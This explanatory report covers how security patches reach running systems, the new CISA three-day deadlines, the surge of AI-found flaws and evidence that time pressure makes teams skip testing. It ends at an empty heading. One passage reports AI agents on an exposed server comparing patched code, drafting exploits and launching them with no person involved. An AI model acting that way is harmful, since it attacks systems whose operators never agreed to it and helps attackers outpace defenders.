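# Rushed security patches and skipped testing when AI finds software flaws faster

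## How does a security patch reach a running system, and where is it checked?

A security patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. Whoever runs the software has to learn that the patch exists, decide how urgent it is, install it and check that it took effect. Administrators and managers have disagreed for decades about how much to test patches before installing them. According to *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, testing first makes a disruption less likely, but it gives attackers more time, occupies staff and can still miss a fault in the patch.

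AI systems now find and exploit flaws quickly, and maintenance teams face demands to install fixes within days or hours. Does that pressure lead them to cut the tests that keep a fix from breaking something else, and how much harm follows? If a patching agent (an AI system that writes, tests or installs patches with little human help) does the work, what should its verification cadence be? The cadence covers which checks the agent runs, in what order and for how long, and what it checks again after installation.

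### From the report to the fix

An invented example shows how a patch reaches a running system. A small library (code that other programs use) called libfold unpacks compressed files. Thousands of programs rely on it, including a hospital group's laboratory system. The three volunteers who write and release libfold are its maker. The hospital group is an operator because it runs the software on its own machines and is responsible for the service. A researcher tells the volunteers that a certain damaged file makes libfold write outside its own memory.

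The volunteers begin with triage, checking whether the report is true and how serious the problem is. The damaged file serves as a proof-of-concept input, meaning one that triggers the vulnerability. Without such an input, nobody can tell whether a fix works. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, which covers the core of the Linux operating system, requires every reporter to supply a way to reproduce the problem, the affected versions, and the conditions under which it occurs. Triage also weeds out many false alarms. Most reports to the kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary bugs.

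Triage may take an afternoon for a clear report, but it can take weeks when the queue is long. Queues have grown, and the kernel developers complain that AI-assisted reports overload them. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a coordinator for several large projects, described processes "bursting at the seams". Those projects keep a report secret for at most 90 days. A real flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the public list of known vulnerabilities.

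Developers often need more than one try to write a correct fix. *Talos* (2017) examined past vulnerabilities and found nine that took between two and six attempts to patch correctly. For the eight that took more than a day, 89% of the time went into constructing the patch, which leaves little for triage and testing combined. Eight old cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the software maker's testing is not the slow part.

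To test the new version, the volunteers feed it the damaged file and see whether it still does harm. They also run regression tests, which check that what worked before the change still works. All this might take minutes for a library this small, while a large system could need a night. The tests catch a fix that fails to remove the flaw or that breaks ordinary files, provided somebody has written a test for the case.

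The kernel developers prefer to handle most bugs in public because a small closed group has limited means of testing and may overlook legitimate uses of the code. However, once they have a fix for an unpublished flaw, they will hold it back for up to seven days, or exceptionally 14, but only if somebody needs that time for quality checks and a coordinated rollout. They release fixes for public flaws immediately. Their rules also require reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. As written, the rules therefore allow no delay for quality checks on fixes for flaws found with AI.

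### Release and repackaging

The volunteers publish libfold's new version, but the hospital gets libfold from a distributor, a project or company such as Debian or Ubuntu that packages thousands of programs into one operating system. Distributors often ship older versions, so their engineers have to adapt the fix to the old code, rebuild the package and test it alongside the other software they ship. This work can reveal that the fix clashes with another package or depends on code the old version never had.

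Private warnings give Linux distributors a head start. Distributors receive them through Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, where an embargo (the agreed period of silence) may last at most 14 days, though the organisers prefer fewer than seven. To join, a distributor needs a record of releasing fixes within ten days of publication. The embargoes Openwall logged in early 2026 include one of 7.2 days for a flaw in an add-on to the remote-login program OpenSSH and one of 14.2 days for a group of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux access-control system.

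Fixes can take much longer to reach a distribution without a warning or a CVE number. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) traced kernel fixes that developers had discussed in private. Ubuntu had two prominent processor-related fixes in place before the flaws became public, but took almost two months to adopt another fix that had no CVE number. This may be partly because of how distributors choose fixes. According to *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (2024), they watch for CVE numbers and complaints from their own users, and often take fixes straight from the main line of development. Of those fixes that named the faulty change they repaired, about 20 to 30% should also have gone into the kernel's long-term-support branch. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that porting of kernel security fixes is usually delayed by dozens of days, and that some fixes waited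 more than half a year because people overlooked them.

### The operator's turn

The hospital now has a package it can install, but its staff first need to find out where libfold runs. The laboratory system uses the distributor's copy, but a billing program may include its own copy, which the distributor's package will not update. The staff also confirm that the patch is genuine and decide how urgent it is, partly by checking the KEV catalogue. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps this list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them.

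The hospital tests the patch again, even though the volunteers and the distributor have already tested it, because neither has seen the hospital's systems. Suppose the fix rejects any file whose stated length is wrong. An old blood analyser in the hospital has always produced files whose stated length is off by a few bytes, and the old libfold unpacked them anyway. After the patch, blood results stop arriving. The volunteers' tests contained no such file, and the new version behaves as they intended. Local settings can cause similar problems, for instance if the hospital switched on an option that few others use. Load can too, because an extra check on each file that takes no noticeable time on a developer's laptop may push a nightly archive job of four million files past its time limit.

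The hospital tests the patch on a copy of the laboratory system, if it has one. Testing takes from a few hours to several days. Many organisations then require someone other than the installer to approve the change and schedule it, a process called change management. The approver can catch a clash with other work, a missing plan for undoing the change, or a reboot scheduled in the middle of a clinic. Urgent changes can usually take a shortened route through testing and approval, and those that do are called emergency changes.

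*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) followed an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers, through meetings held every two weeks. Among 132 delayed tasks over about four years, most of the delays arose during deployment, and the leading cause was coordination between teams. One task in the testing phase, updating old service packs so that newer patches could be installed, was planned for one week and took twelve months. The study covered only delayed tasks in two organisations, so it does not measure how many patches were installed on time, but it suggests that an operator could skip testing entirely and still be slow to patch.

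Installation is best done as a staged rollout, in which the hospital patches a growing share of its machines, with a check between steps. The first small group is the canary, and the time a change runs on one group before it goes to the next is its soak time. For routine patches, Souppaya and Scarfone give the example of a few days with technically skilled users, followed by a few weeks with a larger group of volunteers. In an emergency, they would still use canaries for a few minutes to a few hours, then patch everything else over the following hours or days. Even this short test can reveal a corrupted patch or a program that no longer starts.

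After the patch is installed, staff keep checking that it has taken effect and is still in place. A program that hasn't been restarted may still be using the old code in memory, and restoring an old backup can bring the vulnerability back. If the patch does damage, the hospital needs a rollback, which means returning the system to its previous state by uninstalling the patch, going back to the earlier version or restoring from backup. That may take minutes, or much longer if the new version has already altered stored data. Rollback also reopens the flaw, so the hospital would then want a mitigation, a temporary measure such as a filter that blocks compressed files from outside. It could have used the same filter while it was still testing the patch.

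### Four jobs under one name

"Testing" has covered four different jobs on this route, and a patch can pass one of them and fail another.

Confirming closure means showing that the vulnerability is gone. Testing a patch with a proof-of-concept input takes minutes, but it shows only that one way of exploiting the flaw is blocked. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examined kernel fixes that later needed a second fix, and most were found to be incomplete after 50 to 200 days. In one case, a spelling error in a fix led to a leak of data from memory that went unnoticed for 1,564 days. These figures exclude incomplete fixes that nobody has found yet. An incomplete fix can pass all the usual regression tests because the software still does its ordinary work.

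Regression testing checks that a patch hasn't broken the behaviour that the maker promised and wrote tests for. The maker should do this testing and can largely automate it. Compatibility testing runs the patched software with the programs, settings and devices it will be used with. A distributor can do some of this for its own packages, but only the operator has the equipment that the software must work with, such as the blood analyser.

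Observation in production means watching the patched software do real work. It catches faults that nobody predicted, but real users meet them first, which is why canary groups are small. It is also hard to speed up. Faster computers and AI agents can considerably shorten the other three jobs, but even with better monitoring, a payroll program that runs on the last day of the month will not fail before then.

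### Why release starts a race

Few people know where libfold's flaw is until the volunteers release their fix. Anyone can then compare the old code with the new, and the lines that changed show where the flaw is. An attacker who understands it can try to build an exploit, a working method of attacking a system through the vulnerability. Every machine without the patch is then a possible target. The time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability becoming public and its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first.

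With open-source software, attackers can start studying a fix before most operators can install it. The fix is in a public repository while distributors are still porting it, and *Patch-to-PoC* notes that attackers have used this gap in practice. Kernel developers used to get some protection from the volume of changes. They published the fix without mentioning its importance and trusted that nobody would pick it out among all the other changes.

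That protection is weakening. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a case from May 2026, after the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the first fixes were insufficient and publicly shared a further patch the same day, but told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. An outsider noticed the patch, worked out its significance and published it, which ended the embargo. The secret would not have lasted long anyway, since a second researcher reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim. jefftk also showed the change to three AI models of that spring. All three identified it as a security fix when given the full entry with its description. Given only the code, one identified it with certainty, one rated a security fix probable and one rated it improbable. The test used a single run of each model and included no harmless changes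 for comparison.

Attackers have since automated the whole sequence. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes a server that Google's threat analysts found exposed on the internet. AI agents on the server compared popular web applications before and after patch announcements, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, with no person involved. Google also reported many AI-written exploits that do not work, but an attacker can tolerate many failures.

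Sometimes a flaw can be found without seeing the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents found a flaw once they knew "roughly what it was about", before the public fix existed. jefftk favours very short embargoes in response, arguing that AI speeds up defenders too. That may suit software makers and distributors, whose work is mostly code. A hospital that holds its patching meeting every two weeks gains little from a short embargo and is further behind attackers when the flaw becomes public.

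## How short have patch deadlines become, and how far is AI the cause?

The hospital's fortnightly patching meeting would be too slow under the newest US federal rule, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), whose shortest deadline is three days. CISA issued this binding operational directive (BOD), which civilian federal agencies must follow, on 10 June. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), it also covers federal data on systems that contractors and cloud companies run, and its deadlines include weekends and holidays, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday ends on Monday.

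### Four questions and five deadlines

CISA sets the deadline by asking four questions. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Is the affected machine reachable over a public network such as the internet? Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in? Does a successful attack give them total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control? CISA publishes answers to the questions about the flaw, but each agency must work out which of its machines are exposed. Automox, a company that sells patching software, says CISA treats a machine as exposed unless the agency can prove otherwise.

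CERT/CC's guide *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for every combination. CERT/CC is the Carnegie Mellon University centre that developed the underlying method.

| Machine and attack | In KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | Not in KEV, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
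| Exposed, not automatable | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

Some published summaries get these tiers wrong. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* ties the deadline to how many criteria a flaw meets, but it depends on which ones. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability scanners, lists a three-day deadline for every KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control, but the table allows 14 days if the machine is not publicly reachable and attackers cannot automate the attack.

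Suppose the hospital group belonged to a federal agency, and attackers could automate an attack on libfold that gave them total control. On a web server where patients upload files, staff would have three days to patch, even if nobody had yet used the flaw. On the laboratory machine, which outsiders cannot reach, they would have 60 days. If CISA then added the flaw to the KEV catalogue, both machines would need the patch and a forensic check within three days.

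"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, whenever that comes. CISA allows this delay even for some flaws that give total control. Taking a machine off the internet also extends the deadline for every flaw outside the KEV catalogue. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* reports that 76.7% of flaws get a later deadline this way, though the table implies a higher figure. A KEV flaw that gives total control through an automated attack is due in three days whether or not the machine is on the internet.

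The forensic check is a search for signs that an attacker got in before the patch was installed. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when the flaw enters the KEV catalogue. Within two hours, staff decide whether the flaw calls for the check. By the end of the first 24 hours, they have saved the contents of memory, which would be lost if the machine lost power, and then installed the patch. They start analysing the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third. The steps Inside Privacy lists do not include testing the patch.

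CISA leaves little room for patches that are hard to install. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". The firm reads CISA's FAQ as making the specific patch the default remedy and inviting agencies to contact CISA if they have severe difficulty. It found nothing in the guidance on flaws that have no patch. Cybersecurity Dive warned that agencies may have to disconnect critical systems until a patch arrives and they have validated it.

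Agencies had until 9 August to adapt their procedures, and the deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. CISA will review them each year to decide whether to shorten them further. Even before December, CISA was already giving agencies only days to act. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the order on Tuesday 27 October, during the worldwide effort to repair the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell.

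### What the older rules allowed

Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue, agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten those periods for grave risks. The deadline was the same whether or not a machine was exposed to the internet. A separate 2019 directive covered serious flaws on internet-facing systems, and the new directive replaces both. Agencies now have either three or 14 days to fix a KEV flaw. The bigger change may be that the three-day deadline can apply to a flaw that no one has yet seen attacked.

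Under the 2021 rules, CISA gave no waivers, and agencies had to take a machine off their network if they could not update it in time. But CISA would remove a flaw from its catalogue if the maker's update caused a significant unforeseen problem with greater impact than the flaw itself, and would restore the entry once the maker had fixed the update.

The emergency staged rollout that Souppaya and Scarfone describe still fits a three-day deadline, but their routine one does not. The routine rollout fits a 14-day deadline only if an agency cuts the weeks of use by volunteers.

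SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive carried no penalty for agencies that missed its deadlines. Cloud companies, by contrast, can lose their federal certification if they don't meet new vulnerability rules. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make those rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's new directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. A company that isn't ready by then can keep its certificate under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

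FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's in one respect, because companies must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence otherwise. They are also more flexible, since a company no longer has to fully fix a flaw by the short deadline once a mitigation stops attackers from reaching it over the internet or automating the attack. That could give the company time to test the patch properly.

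Private companies outside these programmes don't have to follow this approach, although CISA (2026) recommends it to any organisation. IANS Research expects other security frameworks and insurers to copy parts of it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, told CyberScoop that India and the United Kingdom had issued similar guidance.

### More flaws, and how few of them attackers use

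Maintenance teams also have far more patches to install than they did a year ago. VulnCheck had counted 100,000 CVEs disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. When CISA wrote its guidance for the 2021 directive, the US database of CVEs, built up over decades, held a little over 160,000. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, according to the security company Qualys, compared with just over 60 in November 2025.

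AI is a plausible cause of much of this rise. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* lists flaws that AI systems had found by early 2026. Google's Big Sleep reported 20 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects in August 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Its later model, Claude Mythos, found thousands across the major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits without human guidance.

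None of these figures shows what share of the 100,000 CVEs AI found. The number of CVEs was already climbing in 2021, when CISA attributed the growth to more attackers and closer scrutiny by researchers. But that older trend doesn't easily explain a twentyfold rise in one company's monthly fixes. Some of the increase could be temporary. One of 12 flaws that the company AISLE found in the encryption library OpenSSL dated from 1998, which suggests that AI is partly clearing a backlog of unknown size.

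Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks on 1,363 of the 100,000 CVEs, or about 1.4%. CISA's 2021 guidance put the share at less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, based on data going back to 2019. The lower figure doesn't show that attackers have become less active, because flaws from 2026 have had less time to be attacked and some attacks go unnoticed. The 1.4% will probably rise as investigators find more cases.

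Even so, 1,363 flaws in less than eleven months is about four a day, and nobody can identify them all in advance. An operator who rushed every patch would spend nearly all that effort on flaws with no known attack, but one who waited for proof of an attack would sometimes patch too late. CISA asks about exposure and automation to try to guess which flaws attackers will choose.

### How fast attackers move depends on who is counting

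Help Net Security quotes an average time to exploit of under 20 hours from Zero Day Clock, a data project, but cautions that the data may be less relevant than they seem and refers readers to a critic. CISA's 2021 guidance shows more variation. Attackers used 42% of all exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days.

Both sets of figures could be accurate, because analysts measure time to exploit using different start dates, end dates and lists of flaws. They might count from when the flaw is discovered, when it becomes public or when the patch comes out. They might stop counting at the first known attack or at the first working exploit, which may exist only in a researcher's laboratory. Help Net Security describes the shrinking gap as the time from discovery to a working exploit, whereas CISA counts from disclosure to use.

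The date of the first known attack also depends on how thoroughly investigators have searched. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that VulnCheck's own catalogue often holds evidence of attacks days, months or even years before CISA lists the flaw. VulnCheck sells access to that evidence, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, a more thorough search of old records can only move the first known attack earlier, which shortens the time to exploit even if attackers haven't changed their behaviour.

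The choice between mean and median matters just as much. In an invented example of five flaws, attackers used one 30 days before disclosure, one on the day itself, and the others 1, 3 and 200 days afterwards. The mean time to exploit is about 35 days, but the median (the middle value) is one day. The 200-day case pulls the mean up, and one flaw that attackers had secretly used for years before disclosure could pull it below zero.

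Now suppose the analyst calculates the mean before the slowest attack has happened. The mean of the other four is minus 6.5 days, so attackers appear to have become 41 days faster, though only the date of the calculation has changed. Every figure for the current year has this problem to some degree, because not enough time has passed to record an attack 200 days after disclosure on a flaw that became public in October 2026. A fair comparison between years would track each year's flaws for the same length of time, for example by counting only attacks within 30 days of disclosure.

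All these averages exclude flaws without a known attack. If the five invented flaws belonged to a group of 100 and the other 95 had no known attack, the mean and median would not change. An average of 20 hours therefore measures how quickly attackers used the flaws they chose, not the chance that they will use a given flaw.

### How much of the pressure comes from AI?

At the June briefing, Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, named AI as the main reason for the shorter deadlines, according to TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*. He said defenders could not take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk. CISA is more cautious in the directive itself, where it writes that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack.

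Attackers were fast before they had AI agents, so it is right to be cautious about how far AI is the cause. According to CISA's figures from the 2021 directive, attackers were already using half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, when agencies had two weeks to patch. A three-day deadline would have been easy to defend then. AI has since made it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, and the server that Google's analysts found is evidence of this, but the published averages are too inconsistent to establish how many days or hours AI has saved attackers.

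AI can also shorten deadlines without any change in the rules. One of CISA's four questions is whether attackers can automate the attack, and the answer depends on what their tools can do. For a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, on an exposed machine, a change from "no" to "yes" cuts the deadline from 14 days to three if the attack gives total control, and from 60 days to 14 if it gives partial control. On an internal machine, the same change means that a flaw that could have waited for the next upgrade must be fixed within 60 days. As AI agents take over more steps of an attack, more flaws will probably get shorter deadlines. FedRAMP allows for this by requiring companies to assume by default that attacks can be automated.

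The evidence that AI is a cause is strongest for the number of patches. Fast attacks were already a problem for operators, and AI appears to have made it worse. The deadlines are partly a response to a danger that officials expect to grow, but CISA also acted because organisations were getting worse at patching the flaws it had told them to fix first.

### Deadlines of days, repairs that take weeks

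Butera and his colleague Jonathan Spring, both quoted in CyberScoop, took their figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of their KEV vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the old two-week deadline and 14 times the new three-day one.

The true delay may be longer. If organisations left roughly three quarters of these flaws partly or wholly unfixed, the median of 43 days presumably covers only the flaws they finished fixing. On the other hand, the figures describe organisations in general, most of which had no duty to meet CISA's deadlines. A flaw also counts as fully fixed only once every machine has the patch, so an organisation could protect its exposed servers in two days and still appear in the statistics as taking six weeks.

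CISA expects agencies to make up the time by doing less elsewhere. At one large agency it analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day tier, and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. That would save real work, but the analysis covers a single agency and predates the autumn's surge in patches. Even 1% can be a lot of work. A hypothetical agency with 500,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would have 5,000 to fix within three days, although one patch might deal with hundreds of them.

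Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often, and he doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. Butera told reporters that agencies should be able to meet them. The Forrester analyst Erik Nost thinks large organisations have the staff to do so and smaller ones will struggle. He told TechTarget that most companies still don't patch fully automatically, and that those using automated patching mostly apply it to less critical systems.

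Agencies will spend some of the three days working out which deadline applies. CISA says it publishes its assessments of automation and technical impact for every CVE, but Garrity found them for only 45.8%. An agency has to assess the rest itself. VulnCheck sells a product that fills this gap, and the missing entries may include many old flaws that no longer matter. But if a new flaw has no entry, the agency has to fit both the assessment and the testing into the same few days.

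## What do maintenance teams leave out when the deadline is short?

An agency that spends two of its three days working out which deadline applies has one day left for testing. If the tests take longer than that, staff must shorten them or miss the deadline. Even when no single deadline is tight, a team can skip tests because more patches arrive than it can test. A manager may also approve a patch without knowing which systems it will affect.

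These problems often occur together but need different remedies. Extra testers can clear a backlog, but they can't make a weekly billing run happen sooner. The hospital's approver would still not know that the blood analyser depends on libfold, even with extra testers or a later deadline.

### When the tests take longer than the deadline

The Australian health agency that Dissanayake and colleagues followed gave staff two days after each monthly patch release to collect information about the patches, until the end of the first week to assess them, until the end of the second to test them and until the end of the fourth to install them. On that schedule, a three-day deadline would pass before testing was due to start.

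Research on software development gives some idea of what people drop when they are short of time. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers. Interviews in that literature suggest that hurried developers cut code reviews, documentation and unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. In a survey of 226 people, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviews, making it the most common one. Verner and colleagues studied eight projects and concluded that in six of them, unrealistic delivery dates led teams to skip quality checks, and the projects then failed. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports that when the developers of the Firefox browser moved to rapid releases, they had to bring in extra testers and also reduced the coverage of their regression tests.

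Quality usually falls under time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues counted nine quantitative papers in which it was lower and three in which it was higher. The count is rough because both groups include differences that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers suspect that quality falls because people spend less time on the work, not because stress makes them worse at it. If so, staying calm does not make a team safer when it cuts its tests in half.

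Pressure also made people more efficient in most of the studies that measured efficiency. Seven papers found faster work or less effort, two found that pressure helped only up to a point, and two found that it made people less efficient.

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, expected a U-shaped curve, with moderate pressure shortening projects and heavy pressure lengthening them. They defined schedule pressure as the share of the estimated time that the customer had negotiated away. If a project needs ten months and the customer allows eight, the pressure is 20%. Kuutila and colleagues report that across 66 company projects, project length followed the U-shaped curve for budget pressure, but tighter schedules went with shorter projects. Tighter schedules also went with more defects for a given program size (a correlation of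 0.51), though that figure doesn't allow for other differences between the projects. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) found a U-shaped curve for schedule pressure and no significant effect on quality. Kuutila and colleagues trust this paper less because it omits the sample size.

These were whole projects, from design to delivery, so the results may not apply to a patch. The cut in time may also be much larger for a patch. Reducing a 14-day patching routine to three days is a schedule pressure of 79% by Nan and Harter's formula.

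The best evidence that moderate pressure can help testers comes from the experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues. They asked 54 students to look for defects in a software specification and design tests from it. Most students did this once with time pressure, created by giving more course credit for finishing sooner, and once without. Students under pressure found 5.9 defects an hour, compared with 4.3 without it, and their tests were about as good. They found slightly fewer defects in total (4.3 against 4.8). That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. Students who worked longer tended to find more. The researchers recommend moderate pressure only for limited periods and for simple, well-defined tasks.

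Students in that experiment decided when to stop. Salman and Turhan (2018), in *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing*, set a fixed limit instead, which is closer to a patch deadline. They asked 87 graduate students to design tests for a music app, a task that had taken 45 minutes on average in a pilot. Some students had 30 minutes and regular reminders of the time, while the others had 60. The researchers compared each student's tests with a master list of 68. In the first of two yearly sessions, hurried students covered 12.1% of the list and the others 13.8%. In the second, hurried students covered 11.4% and the others 14.9%, so the hurried group covered nearly a quarter less.

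The hurried students did not rate their own performance significantly lower. A tester who doesn't notice the gaps can't warn the person who approves the patch. Professionals might judge their own work more accurately than students designing tests on paper, but the experiment provides no evidence that teams can rely on testers to say when they have done too little.

Hurried testers may also choose different tests. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined an experiment with three replications. Testers designed more tests of behaviour that the specification described than of behaviour it left out, and time pressure made the imbalance worse. The original experiment had not found this effect of time pressure, and results varied between sites. Interviews with 12 testers, in *What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior*, also linked time pressure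 to tests that confirm expected behaviour. A hurried tester at the hospital would probably check that libfold still unpacks normal files and rejects the researcher's damaged one, but would be likely to miss the blood analyser's odd files, because no specification mentions them.

### When patches outnumber the testers

Suppose the hospital can test 10 patches a week but receives 15, none of them urgent and each with a 14-day deadline. The backlog grows by five patches a week, so after four weeks it stands at 20, which is two weeks of work. From then on, any new patch that waits its turn will miss its deadline. To keep up, the team must spend a third less time on each patch, skip some patches altogether or find more testers.

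"We don't always have time to fully test every update," Cliff Steinhauer, a director at the National Cybersecurity Alliance, told Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*), because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws. He expects the volume to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. His organisation is a non-profit, so he has less to sell than most of the people who have commented. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also spoke of a "deluge of patches", but his company sells products to organisations facing one.

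Kuutila and colleagues describe a study in which Cataldo measured time pressure in software projects split between several sites by how much the number of completed tasks varied from month to month. The expected number of defects was 47% higher at the top of that scale than at the bottom. Cataldo studied developers' mistakes, so this doesn't establish that overloaded teams skip tests, but it suggests that a surge of work can do harm even if the yearly total is manageable.

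Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reported that the bank took on 1,000 temporary staff to work through patches and other fixes for flaws that AI had found. According to Forlini, they joined 3,000 of the bank's own staff, increasing the workforce for this task by a third. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (2026), in *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工*, reported that the contractors started in the second quarter, and that chief executive Brian Moynihan had feared the bank could not fix everything quickly enough without them. He put the cost at more than $200 million, but that includes work on money-laundering controls, and he didn't break it down.

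An experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, summarised by Kuutila and colleagues, gives some support for adding testers. Each hurried tester found fewer defects than an unhurried one, but more per hour. By combining the results of several hurried testers, the researchers could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, although someone then had to remove duplicate reports. Mäntylä and colleagues later cautioned that the two groups had worked under unequal conditions. New staff also need time to learn the systems, and usually the people who know those systems best have to teach them. Fred Brooks argued in the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

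On 24 November, Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that Moynihan blamed recent banking glitches on security patching in real time. So the extra staff did not prevent every failure. A fully tested patch can still fail, so the glitches don't prove that the bank skipped tests. Moynihan also had a reason to blame patching, because customers are likely to forgive a bank for fixing its security too eagerly.

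### When the approver sees only a recommendation

Amit Shah, founder of the AI company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI system can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch, he said, "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". He called this a failure of implementation. His business gives him a reason to blame how companies use AI tools rather than the tools themselves, but his description is plausible. A request to patch libfold might include the CVE number, the severity and the deadline, but no mention of the blood analyser.

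In this case the approval no longer works as a check, even though the approver hasn't decided to skip one. The team's records would still list the patch as reviewed, so this kind of omission would be the hardest to count.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of decisions. Fehrenbacher and Smith, also in the review by Kuutila and colleagues, tracked people's eye movements while they chose software to buy. Under time pressure, people focused on general topics over details, felt less confident, and were more willing to postpone the decision. They searched for information best when they were under time pressure and had to write down their reasons. An approval form could similarly ask the approver to list the systems that depend on the patched software.

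People short of time also tend to stick with what they already believe. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper about pathologists working with AI, cites research by Ask and Granhag in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs and less on new information. If an approver already believes the AI's recommendation is sound, a short deadline could likewise make them rely more on that belief and less on new information. This is only an analogy, because neither work covers people who approve patches.

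A habit of fast decisions can also silence people who do see a problem. Perlow and colleagues observed an internet start-up for 19 months. Quick decisions had at first helped the company grow, and its managers came to believe they had to keep deciding faster. Eventually, Kuutila and colleagues report, the managers dismissed sound objections because they cared more about deciding quickly than deciding well.

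### Why each shortcut looks reasonable

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel explains skipped work as an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, which doesn't require anyone to be careless. People rarely have the time and information to be both quick and thorough, so they continually give up some of one for the other. His book *The ETTO Principle* (2009) lists everyday justifications for doing less, including these: it looks fine, it is normally all right, somebody has already checked it, or somebody will check it later.

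Several of these would apply to libfold. The hospital's staff could assume that the volunteers and the distributor have already tested the patch, while the volunteers could assume that each operator will test it before use. Both would be partly right, but neither group has tested the patch with the blood analyser. Hollnagel also stresses that the same shortcuts contribute to most work that goes well, so people tend to call them negligent only after something has gone wrong.

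Suppose, for illustration, that one patch in 100 would break something that the hospital's tests could have caught, and that the hospital installs ten patches a week without testing them. It would have about one such failure every ten weeks. Skipping the test for each of the other 99 patches would save half a day and do no visible harm, so staff would come to believe that the test was unnecessary. If the hospital began installing 50 patches a week, still without testing them, it would have a failure about every two weeks, even though the risk from each patch had not changed.

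Fear of missing a deadline also encourages shortcuts. Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) mathematically models developers who care about quality but worry that a missed deadline will hurt their careers. Managers often add slack to the schedule to prevent shortcuts, but in the model this doesn't always preserve quality. Kuutila and colleagues summarise Austin's advice as setting aggressive deadlines that people are allowed to miss. Regulators can't easily follow that advice. A cloud company that could lose its federal certificate has a strong reason to meet the patching rules, and an auditor can see a missed deadline much more easily than a shortened test.

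### How often teams skip tests

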